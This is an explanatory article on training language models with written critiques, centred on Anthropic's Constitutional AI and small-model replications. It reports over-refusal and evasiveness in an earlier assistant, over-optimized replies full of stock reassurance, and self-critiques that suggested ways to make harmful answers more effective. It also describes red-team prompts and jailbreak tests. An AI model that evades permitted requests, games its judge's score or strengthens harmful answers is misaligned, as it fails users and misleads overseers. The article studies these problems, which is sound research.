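# Learning from natural-language critiques of model outputs

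## What a written critique adds to a score

Methods for learning from natural-language critiques train language models using written comments on their answers. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people want. This further training has mostly used example answers for the model to imitate, or scores and rankings of model answers. A critique instead describes what is wrong or right with a particular answer, and can come from a person, another model or the model that gave the answer.

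Each data point is a triple, which *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) represents as a prompt x, an answer y and a judgment j, its term for the critique. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The prompt x asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The answer y, from the open model Qwen3-8B, returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The critique j is "Don't include n." Python's `range` excludes its second argument, so the answer includes n, and the fix is `list(range(1, n))`.

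Most programmers would have included n too, so the critique supplies a requirement that nobody could have inferred from the prompt. That is much of its value, but it also creates a risk, because a model that generalised freely from this one comment would start leaving out n for people who meant exactly what they wrote.

### Four signals about one answer

If the only signal is that a function failed a test, training gets one bit of information, which is consistent with many faults, such as a syntax error, a list that starts at 0, or a missing `return`. The model has to produce more answers, and what made the difference has to be inferred from which ones pass and which fail.

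A preference pair is no more informative. If a rater compares the answer above with one that stops at n − 1 and also includes a paragraph of explanation, and picks the second, the label does not show whether the rater chose it for the endpoint or the explanation. A full demonstration, such as `list(range(1, n))` written by an expert, specifies every token but does not separate the tokens that matter from the expert's habits. If the expert had written a loop, the model would have learned to write loops as well.

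The critique identifies the fault without rejecting the rest of the code. It doesn't include the repaired code, so it is only useful to a model that already knows how `range` treats its endpoint. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes text feedback as richer than a score and cheaper than a demonstration. A Stanford AI Lab blog post, *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, gives the example of a judge who admires a cake's ganache and wants far more cherries, but records only "4/5". Scoring each step of the baking would still leave out what went wrong and how to fix it.

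### What the signals cost

According to the post, writing a critique adds little work because evaluators have already done the reasoning by the time they give a score. The measurements only partly support this.

In OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) timed their annotators' work: about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, another 4 to write a summary of it, and 1.5 to compare two model summaries. They estimated that a comparison provides less than one bit of information, while a demonstration could provide thousands. Yet training on comparisons scaled better than imitating demonstrations, so the number of bits is a poor measure of how useful feedback is. One likely reason is that annotators were comparing summaries the model itself had written.

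Few such timings exist for critiques in free prose. The closest evidence comes from studies in which annotators mark the faulty stretches of an answer and label the fault. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, found that marking the errors in one long answer took about 6 minutes, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. Annotators in an earlier project had taken about 15 minutes to write an answer from scratch. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, report that marking, explaining and ranking a pair of answers took 455 seconds, against 419 for ranking alone. Human judges also preferred the model that learned from the marked-up answers, with an Elo rating (a scale built from head-to-head wins) of 1634 against 1465. The 95 percent interval for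 that gap ran from 4 to 247 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the gap uncertain.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of simulating individual evaluators, reports a contrasting result. A bare judgment took under a minute, while spoken reasoning was by far the most time-consuming signal to collect, as well as the most informative. The two results are compatible if the difference comes from reading time. CH-Wang and colleagues gave their annotators deliberately hard questions and two long answers to study before ranking, and let them explain mostly by ticking boxes. When items are short, explaining the judgment takes most of the time.

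A written critique may still be worth collecting. *LILO* (2025) reports that in Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for good experimental settings in few trials, one statement in ordinary language could outperform as many as 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, mainly at the start of the search. This result is about guiding a search and may not carry over to changing a model's weights.

Feedback costs much less when a model writes it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one piece of human preference data in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a piece of AI feedback costs under a cent. In *Text2Grad* (2025), which turns critiques into rewards for specific spans of text, model-written annotation cost about a tenth of a cent per sample. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI feedback the reverse.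 A model critic tends to repeat the same mistake, so its errors don't average out during training.

### How a signal changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Given a prompt and an example answer y*, it adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the next token after the prompt and the tokens so far. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss; at 0.1 it adds 2.3. Training thus concentrates on the places where the model would have written something else, such as the `+ 1` in the example.

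When people can rank answers but not write them, developers often train a reward model, a second network that gives an answer a score r. The usual version assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ depends only on the difference in score:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that scores 2 points higher than another has about an 88 percent chance of being preferred. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts from the starting model. They measure this drift by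 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. It works straight from preference pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

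Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and β controls how closely the new model stays to it. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with each probability compared with its value under the starting model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning common in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

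$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G).$$

(The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If one answer in four passes, it has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Every token in an answer also gets the same advantage, so in the Python example the correct `list` and `range` get the same negative advantage as the incorrect `+ 1`.

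Distillation avoids both troubles by training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. In the on-policy form the student writes the answer, and training minimises

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The signal covers every position and every possible next token, but it requires a better teacher, which a developer trying to surpass existing models may not have. Hübotter and colleagues avoid this requirement by using self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model after it has read the critique.

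### Using a critique once, or keeping it

A critique can also improve an answer without any training. If a user adds "Don't include n" to the conversation and asks again, a competent model will probably correct the function, but the next user who sends the original prompt will get the old answer. In their survey of the field, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make this difference the main dividing line: feedback given while the model is answering affects only that episode unless it is stored in memory, whereas feedback used in training changes the weights and therefore all later answers. The same error message may help a coding agent fix a patch and later enter its training data.

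Feedback can improve outputs substantially without training the model. The Stanford post describes Feedback Descent, in which one model critiques a candidate and another edits it, for up to 1,000 rounds. In a search for drug-like molecules, the method improved the text describing the molecule and needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulator calls than a specialised reinforcement learning method. Song and colleagues used Feedback Descent as a baseline, and it raised a small model's story-writing score from 4.20 to 8.25 out of 10. However, it left accuracy at about 6 percent on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers.

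Song and colleagues also show that training with critiques can do little to improve a model's first answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO over two turns, in which it answered, received a critique, and answered again. It got 35 percent of the puzzles right on the first answer, no better than the 37 percent from ordinary GRPO without critiques. The model had learned to use critiques, but users do not normally supply one before the first answer.

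In the most direct test of what the words add, the same experimenters replaced each critique with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Under their version of self-distillation, full critiques gave better results than these bare verdicts, but under plain two-turn GRPO, the swap made little difference to first answers on the puzzles. The extra information in a critique seems to affect the model's weights only when the training objective provides a way for it to do so. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques, so part of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge of the solutions.

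The value of a critique also depends on whose answers the critic has read. Xu and colleagues call training offline when the triples come from an existing collection, typically of other models' answers, and online when the critic comments on what the model in training has just written. Anyone can reuse offline critiques, but they may address faults this model does not have. A model that never writes `n + 1` has little to gain from the critique in the example, and if it often omits `return`, the collection may contain nothing about that mistake. Online critiques address the model's actual faults and can follow them as they change, but the critic has to keep running throughout training.

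### Routes from critique to weights

Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods along a "compression spectrum". Methods at one end keep the full critique in the training data. Methods further along use it only to choose which answers to keep as examples. The next group reduces it to a score for each step of reasoning, and methods at the far end reduce it to a single preference between two answers. The ordering is useful but slightly misleading about revisions. The survey puts early work on imitating revised answers at the uncompressed end, although the model in that work trained only on the revised answers and never saw the critiques. The uncompressed end is also not always better, since a model that trains with critiques in view may learn to obey them when they are wrong.

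Researchers disagree most openly about whether it helps to have the model predict the critique. Xu and colleagues object that the answer comes before the critique, so getting better at writing critiques need not improve the answers. Song and colleagues added critique prediction to reinforcement learning and reached 88 percent on the logic puzzles, compared with 37 percent for reward alone. The objection may still hold for critique prediction by itself, since they tested it as a supplement to a reward that already favoured correct answers.

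The table uses the Python example to show five routes, with ŷ as the revised answer. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on a model's revisions of its own answers, uses the first route. Contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT), proposed by Xu and colleagues, uses the second.

| Route | What training does | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the revision | Makes `list(range(1, n))` more likely: $-\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$ | The repair, in full | The critique's wording; the fact that the first answer was faulty |
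| Penalise faulty words | Makes `+ 1` less likely: $-\log(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}))$ at the faulty tokens | The place of the fault | The reason, and any suggested repair |
| Distil the informed model | Moves predictions made without j towards those made with j | The critique's effect on the odds of each token | Whatever the model could not make use of in the critique |
| Predict the critique | Makes "Don't include n" more likely as a comment on y: $-\log p_\theta(j \mid x, y)$ | Every word of the critique | Nothing from the text, but it gives no direct push towards a better answer |
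| Convert it to reward | Gives y, or parts of it, a low score for reinforcement learning | The verdict, and the place of the fault if parts have their own scores | The reason and the repair |

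## Constitutional AI's cycle of critique, revision and training

Constitutional AI trains a language model to imitate its own revisions of harmful answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed the method at the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Earlier researchers had trained models on revisions guided by people's comments, and the main change was to have the model write the comments itself.

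Anthropic's previous assistant was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. When the requests were harmful, these people tended to reward evasive answers. As a result, the assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted an assistant that would engage with such requests and explain its objections. They also wanted to avoid human labels of harm, which take time to collect and which nobody can read through to find out what a model has learned from them.

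Constitutional AI replaces human labels of harmfulness with a constitution, a set of principles that describe in ordinary language what to look for in an answer. Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the only one that uses critiques, a model critiques and revises its own answers, and another copy learns to imitate the revisions. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model picks the better of two answers, and its choices become a reward.

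### From a harmful answer to a training example

The process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. Such a model can follow an instruction to criticise itself, and it readily gives harmful answers, which the process can then correct. The prompts come from red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output.

In the researchers' example, the prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model agrees and recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then add a prewritten request to the conversation, asking the model to identify ways its last answer was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. In its critique, the model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers then ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.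 In its revision, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and warns of legal trouble.

Each training example contains only the original question and the revised answer, so the critique can affect the new model only through the changes it prompted in that answer.

The cycle can repeat because a question followed by a revision has the same form as a question followed by a first answer. The researchers ran it four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. The model sometimes wrote a revision when it should have written a critique, or the reverse. The researchers fixed this by adding a few worked examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting).

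The data set included 182,831 red-team prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model generated 140,335. Four critique-revision pairs per prompt produced about 731,000 revisions. To preserve helpfulness, the researchers also took 135,296 ordinary prompts written by people and sampled two answers to each from the helpful-only model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and these answers, passing through the data once. The pretrained model had not been trained as an assistant, so it had to learn both helpfulness and harmlessness from these examples.

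Bai and colleagues do not make clear which revisions they used for fine-tuning. In the introduction they say they used the final revisions, but when describing the method, they say they used revisions from every step. Revisions would make up about 73 percent of the fine-tuning examples if they used every step's revisions, and about 40 percent if they used only the final ones.

### What the revisions changed

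The researchers measured the supervised stage in two ways, one of which was to compare finished models. Crowdworkers held conversations in which they saw answers from two models at each turn and picked the better one. Across 24 model versions, this gave 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, which the researchers converted into Elo scores.

The model trained on revisions was less harmful than the helpful-only model that had written them, but more harmful than an assistant trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either. It was more helpful and less harmful than the pretrained model, though that is a weak baseline.

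The researchers scored the revisions with a 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained on human comparisons. Scores for harmlessness, and for helpfulness and harmlessness combined, rose with every revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. Part of that fall is an intended effect of the method, because all the prompts in this test were red-team prompts, and an answer that no longer explains how to get into a neighbour's wifi gets a lower score for helpfulness alone. The fall does not show how the model would respond to an ordinary request.

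The steady rise in harmlessness also needs cautious interpretation. Bai and colleagues warn that preference-model scores become less reliable at high values. When they read the samples, they found that the first revision had nearly always removed most of the harm and that later revisions made small changes.

Later rounds can change an answer without fixing a fault, as in the Constitutional AI paper's example of a question about stealing from a grocery store. The first critique correctly identifies practical advice on committing a crime, and the first revision replaces the advice with a suggestion to try food banks. In the second round, the critique describes the answer as perfect, and the revision changes a few words. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, although it already does. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children,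 and the revision removes it, so the last two rounds partly cancel out. The random draw of principles probably explains some of this, since one of them concerns suitability for children.

### Learning from comparisons

The reinforcement learning stage follows RLHF, except that a model replaces the people who judge harm. The model from the supervised stage generates two answers to a red-team prompt. A feedback model, usually one with only pretraining, then receives a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, a principle and the two answers, and completes it with (A) or (B). One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

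The researchers had some evidence that a model could do this job. They tested models on 438 pairs of answers with known rankings. About half the pairs were written to be difficult, including some in which a harmless and useful reply should beat an evasive one. Larger models did better, particularly when they reasoned in writing before choosing, and performed nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

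The label is a probability. If the feedback model gives the two options probabilities p(A) and p(B), the label is

$$q = \frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}.$$

With p(A) = 0.35 and p(B) = 0.15, for example, q is 0.7. A hard label would round this up to 1 and lose the doubt. The preference model, which gives each answer a score r, can learn from the soft label through a small extension of the usual loss:

$$L = -q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

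For a single pair with label $q$, this loss is lowest when the gap between the scores equals $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A label of 0.7 gives a gap of about 0.85, while a label of 1 pushes the scores apart without limit. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the feedback model was well calibrated, meaning that options it gave a 70 percent chance of being right were right about 70 percent of the time.

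The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the feedback model reasons step by step before it chooses. They used the helpful-only model for this because it wrote better reasoning. The reasoning usually ended by naming one of the options, so the model then gave that option a probability close to 1. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a target score gap of 4.6. The researchers therefore clamped the labels, first to between 20 and 80 percent, which helped slightly, and then to between 40 and 60 percent, which helped more. At 60 percent, the target gap is only 0.41. Labels clamped this tightly still record which answer the feedback model preferred, but almost nothing about its confidence. Without clamping, however, the final models learned to give more extreme responses.

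The preference model was trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons of harmlessness, one for each red-team prompt, and on 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness made by people. Reinforcement learning then made the supervised-stage model more likely to give answers that the preference model scored highly. It used the earlier prompts and nearly a million more that a model had generated.

The reinforcement learning stage uses no critiques. The closest thing to one is the chain-of-thought reasoning, a written assessment of two answers, but training keeps only the label it produces. Critiques influence the final model only through the model that this stage starts from, which also generates the answers to be compared.

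### What the second stage added

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues measured Elo scores relative to the supervised-stage model, and the final model was significantly more harmless without losing much helpfulness. It also beat the assistant trained on human labels of harm. Chain-of-thought labels made it slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than labels without reasoning. A separate test used 64 hand-picked red-team prompts, with 256 answers to each, scored by a model trained to predict human ratings of harm from 0 to 4. The harm scores fell steadily as training went on, while the helpful-only model became more harmful.

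All these runs began from the supervised-stage model, so they don't show how well reinforcement learning would have worked without any revisions. According to Bai and colleagues, the revisions support reinforcement learning by shifting the model towards acceptable answers at the start, which leaves less exploring to do. Other evidence suggests that AI comparisons can work well without revisions. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) trained a model on AI comparisons with no critique-and-revision stage. Human raters judged 88 percent of its answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for a model trained on human comparisons and 64 percent for the fine-tuned model from which both started. Training on AI feedback also improved on the starting model when the AI judge was no larger than the model being trained.

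The win over human labels is hard to interpret because the comparison changed both the source of the feedback and what the feedback was meant to reward. For the final tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The assistant trained on human labels had learned from older data, collected without that instruction, which probably rewarded evasion and so put it at a disadvantage. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, it replied that it would not respond, while the Constitutional AI model objected to the wording and discussed affordable housing and support services. Many people would prefer the second reply, but the difference may not be due to the source of the feedback alone.

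Too much reinforcement learning made models overly harsh, or led them to attach stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to red-team prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were and that it was there to listen. Another response rejected a stereotype about Asians, then encouraged the user to become an equal opportunity employer and consider therapy. This is over-optimization, where the score from an imperfect judge keeps rising while the answers get worse. Reassurance had probably helped replies win comparisons in some conversations, and training spread it to others where it made no sense.

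The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, drew from all 16 principles when labelling comparisons, and used soft or clamped labels. They reported that these changes helped, though they judged the improvement mainly by reading the answers. All three changes affected the comparisons used to train the preference model, which had been rewarding the stock phrases. Better critiques in the supervised stage would not have affected that model.

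### Whether the critiques were necessary

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the supervised stage needs critiques. In a simpler version, the model revised its first answer without critiquing it. They scored both kinds of revision for harmlessness with the same 52-billion-parameter preference model.

For small models, revisions made after a critique generally scored higher than revisions made without one. For large models, they always scored higher, but only slightly. The researchers read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model and found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Even so, its revisions were usually less harmful than its first answers.

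One explanation is that the revision request already contains most of what the model needs. The request is for an answer without "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content", and a capable model can recognize that advice on hacking fits that description. Writing a critique first adds a reasoning step that helps a small model but that a large model can do without. In the earlier Python example, by contrast, the critique "Don't include n" supplied information that was missing from the request. The result from Constitutional AI therefore applies to self-critique of fairly obvious faults, and is only weak evidence about critiques that provide information the model doesn't have.

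The test scored revisions but did not compare models trained on them, so training could still have widened or erased a small difference in the text. The scores also came from a preference model that is least reliable for high scores, where the large models' revisions would be, and this may have hidden a real difference.

The researchers kept the critiques because they may give people some view of the model's reasoning and may help a model uncover subtle harms or unintended consequences. The first reason fits poorly with their own findings. If an inaccurate critique is followed by a good revision, the revision was probably responding to something else, and a person who read the critique to find out why the answer changed would be misled. The second reason is more plausible, but red-team prompts about theft and hacking are a poor test of it because their harm is seldom subtle.

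Bevan (2024), in *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, trained models on both kinds of revision, those made with critiques and those made without. He used Mistral Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and red-team prompts in eight languages. After fine-tuning on revisions, he applied DPO to pairs in which the revision was preferred and the original harmful answer was rejected. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged answers to 600 new prompts. It rated 31 percent of answers harmful for a baseline without the safety data, 25 percent for the model trained on critiqued revisions, and 14 percent for the model trained on revisions made without critiques.

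Going by the earlier result, critiques should have helped at 12 billion parameters. Bevan suspects that the data were at fault. Many of his revisions opened with chatter such as "Sure, here's the revised response", and this was much more common when the model had written a critique first. He filtered out what he could but did not find the cause. His experiment is weak evidence that critiques hurt small models in general, but it does show that a critique step can add noise to the training data, and that this noise can outweigh any benefit from the critique.

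### Smaller models

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to repeat the whole procedure on a small model, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3-8B. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, then had it answer, critique and revise, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 final revisions. In the second stage, she trained it with DPO on about 5,000 pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair, so the small model supplied its own feedback only in the supervised stage.

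On HEx-PHI, a set of red-team prompts, the attack success rate (the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer) fell from 71 to 42 percent, a relative drop of 40.8 percent. Helpfulness also fell, with the score on MT-Bench dropping 9.8 percent, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. In MT-Bench, a strong model grades answers to two-turn conversations.

Zhang attributes the loss to the model declining toxic questions, but MT-Bench covers writing, mathematics, coding and similar tasks, where there should be little to decline. The first-turn score hardly changed, from 6.84 to 6.63, while the second-turn score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. A model that has trouble continuing a conversation would produce that pattern, and in some outputs the trained model kept repeating closing pleasantries, wishing the user a great day and thanking them for using the chatbot.

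Zhang calls this model collapse, a decline that can occur when models train on model-generated text. She traced it to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The 8-billion-parameter model had apparently learned the repetition along with the content.

Zhang acted on that diagnosis in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* by cleaning the training data. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, removed loops, emojis and cut-off sentences from the revisions, and later from the pairs of answers used for DPO, under instructions to leave every refusal as strong as it was. Training then ran smoothly, and by the end the model favoured the preferred answer in 68 percent of pairs, up from 32 percent early in the run. This supports the idea that dirty data caused much of the trouble. However, Zhang did not measure repetition,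 harmfulness or helpfulness in the finished model, which could still loop when it writes even though its training curves were smooth.

Two projects with Mistral 7B, another small open model, had less trouble. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) reports that the trained model avoided harmful output on all 10 test prompts, against 5 for the baseline. With a jailbreak prompt, which urges the model to ignore its rules, the scores were 5 and 1. Fine-tuning on the revisions alone did as well as adding DPO. MT-Bench scores rose slightly, perhaps because the revisions came from a model that was already a good assistant. A course project, *Contextual Constitutional AI*, found a similar safety gain on the same 10 prompts, from 6 to 10, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.62 to 6.01. Ten prompts can show that the method has some effect, but they are too few to show how reliable it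 is.

| Study | Model | Second stage | Harm, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Llama 3-8B | DPO on GPT-4o's comparisons | Attack success 71% → 42% | 6.05 → 5.46 |
| Hugging Face | Mistral 7B | DPO, revision preferred to first answer | Safe on 5 of 10 → 10 of 10 | About 6.25 → 6.38, before DPO |
| *Contextual Constitutional AI* | Mistral 7B | DPO, revision preferred to first answer | Safe on 6 of 10 → 10 of 10 | 6.62 → 6.01 |
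| Bevan | Mistral Nemo 12B | DPO, revision preferred to first answer | Harmful answers 31% → 25% with critiques, 14% without | Not measured |

Three of these four studies used DPO to train models on pairs consisting of a revision and the answer it replaced. The effect of the critique therefore carries over into the second stage, unlike in the original method, and the results of these three studies do not test AI comparisons.

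### Noticing harm and removing it

Safety scores for a finished model don't show which step of the cycle went wrong. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) examined the steps separately in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a version of Llama trained to reason using outputs from DeepSeek-R1. They first removed each model's tendency to refuse using abliteration, which suppresses one direction in the model's internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, critiqued its answers and revised them. The study involved no fine-tuning.

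The two Llama-based models reduced harm the most, and the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs eliminated it in several categories. Gemma and Qwen improved little, mainly because their critiques failed to identify the harm. Some of those critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Ordinary Llama's critiques often identified the harm, but its revisions kept the harmful content and added warnings. The DeepSeek-trained model sometimes made both mistakes.

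The two failures call for different repairs. A model that misses the harm needs a better critic, which might be another model or a person. A more accurate critique would do little for a model that identifies the harm but leaves it in, so the revision step has to improve. If Chacón Menke and Phan had gone on to fine-tune, either failure would have put harmful text into the training data as an answer to imitate. In a related problem, the model in the Mistral 7B course project drew a principle about misogyny to critique an answer about stealing an iPhone, found little misogyny, and produced a revision that still explained the theft.

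Abliteration complicates the comparison between models. It barely affected the Llama models on general tests, but Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7 to 53.7 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Qwen had begun to answer "no" almost every time it was asked whether something was wrong, yet it could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. So abliteration caused at least part of Qwen's poor performance, and the model retained, in some form, the knowledge it needed.

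Small models may also struggle in the reinforcement learning stage, even though it relies on multiple choice. *RLCD* (2023), a study of a rival method, found that AI labels of harmlessness agreed with people more often than chance only when the judge had well over 10 billion parameters and saw worked examples. At 7 billion, the labels were worse than guessing. Small models have improved since then, but the finding helps explain why someone working with an 8-billion-parameter model would use GPT-4o for the comparisons.

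### The claim of a 50-billion-parameter threshold

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) claims that Constitutional AI works properly only in models above a certain size, typically about 50 billion parameters. It argues that in smaller models, revision often makes an answer less coherent even when the result satisfies the constitution, and that the model learns to repeat safety language without understanding it. The survey appeals to "empirical scaling laws" but cites no measurement for the 50 billion figure.

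The number is close to the 52 billion parameters of the largest model that Bai and colleagues used, and may come from it. But their experiments give no reason to treat that size as a minimum, and critiques made the clearest difference to revisions in smaller models. The later studies also count against a threshold. Models of 7, 8 and 12 billion parameters all became less harmful after training on their own revisions, and Hugging Face saw no significant loss of helpfulness.

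The part of the claim about coherence has better support. Llama 3-8B lost coherence after training on defective revisions. But the defects were repeated emojis, which a filter can remove, and neither of the two projects using the slightly smaller Mistral 7B reported the same collapse.

Another reason to distrust a fixed parameter threshold comes from research on whether models can avoid biased or harmful answers when instructed to, without further training. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that this ability emerged at 22 billion parameters. A year and a half later, *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) put the threshold at 3.8 billion. Training had improved, so models of a given size were more capable. The four models that Chacón Menke and Phan tested were all about the same size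 but still failed in different ways.

Larger models may well write better revisions on average, but each of the later studies that trained models on revisions used only one size of model, so their results can't be used to locate a threshold. A developer with a small model would learn more by reading a sample of its critiques and revisions before training on them, since the emojis, the chatter and the instructions for stealing an iPhone that remained after revision were all visible in the text.

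## The written principles that guide the critique

In Constitutional AI, people steer the critiques through written principles and a few worked examples. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for the supervised stage, each consisting of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. The critique request specifies what to look for in the answer, and the revision request specifies what the new answer should achieve.

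Different pairs can therefore lead to different revisions of the same answer. Suppose the model has explained how to get into a neighbour's wifi. Under the principle about criminal activity, it should criticise the hacking advice and remove it. Another principle concerns whether the answer sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist. Neither of its requests mentions harm, so the model might only write a kinder version of the same advice. Under two of the principles, the model also looks for harmful assumptions in the user's message and addresses them politely in the revision. This suits the researchers' aim of an assistant that explains its objections.

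The wording also affects how readily the model finds fault. A request to discuss whether an answer is offensive lets the model conclude that it isn't. Four of the 16 principles instead call for the "strongest argument" that the answer was harmful or could be improved. Such requests may be one reason the critiques were so often overstated.

### More principles or different ones

Bai and colleagues tested whether a constitution with more principles produces less harmful revisions. The number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores from their preference model. They still expected more principles to make the model's behaviour more diverse, which would help in the second stage because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces. They present this gain in diversity as a finding in a caption, but say in the text that they did not study it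 quantitatively.

The lack of an effect on harmlessness is not very surprising. Many of the 16 principles nearly paraphrase one another, and the first revision usually removed most of the harm. A tenth general request to avoid harmful content gives the model little new guidance. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the principles cover different things.

The principles depend on who writes them. Bai and colleagues chose theirs ad hoc for research and argued that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. In Collective Constitutional AI (Huang and colleagues, 2024), participants suggest principles and then vote on a selection of them. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues note in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) that this approach yields general principles, the kind people hold before seeing a particular answer. Their method adds principles drawn from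 people's reactions to actual answers.

### Principles from people's reasons

An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, infers principles from preference pairs. A language model guesses which principles could explain the raters' choices, and the method keeps those that best predict the choices overall. These guesses can be wrong. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask for clarification, and the rater prefers the longer one. A model might infer that people want more detail, but the rater explains in writing that the other answer seemed snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English".

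Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from two sets of human comments: raters' reasons for preferring one answer to another, from HelpSteer2, and survey responses about how AI should behave in general, from PRISM. A language model rewrites each comment as one or more principles, and the method then groups similar principles and summarises the most central ones in each group. It scores the HelpSteer2 principles by how well they predict the raters' choices. The survey responses contain no such choices, so for PRISM the method favours groups whose principles closely agree. The final constitution takes five principles from each source.

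The researchers compared this constitution with one of equal length that Inverse Constitutional AI produced from HelpSteer2 preferences. Of 51 people who read both, 41 preferred the new one for personal use and 10 the older one. For governing AI behaviour across the United States, the split was 40 to 10, with one tie. But when another 50 people rated individual principles without seeing either constitution as a whole, the older method's principles averaged slightly higher on every measure, most clearly on fairness.

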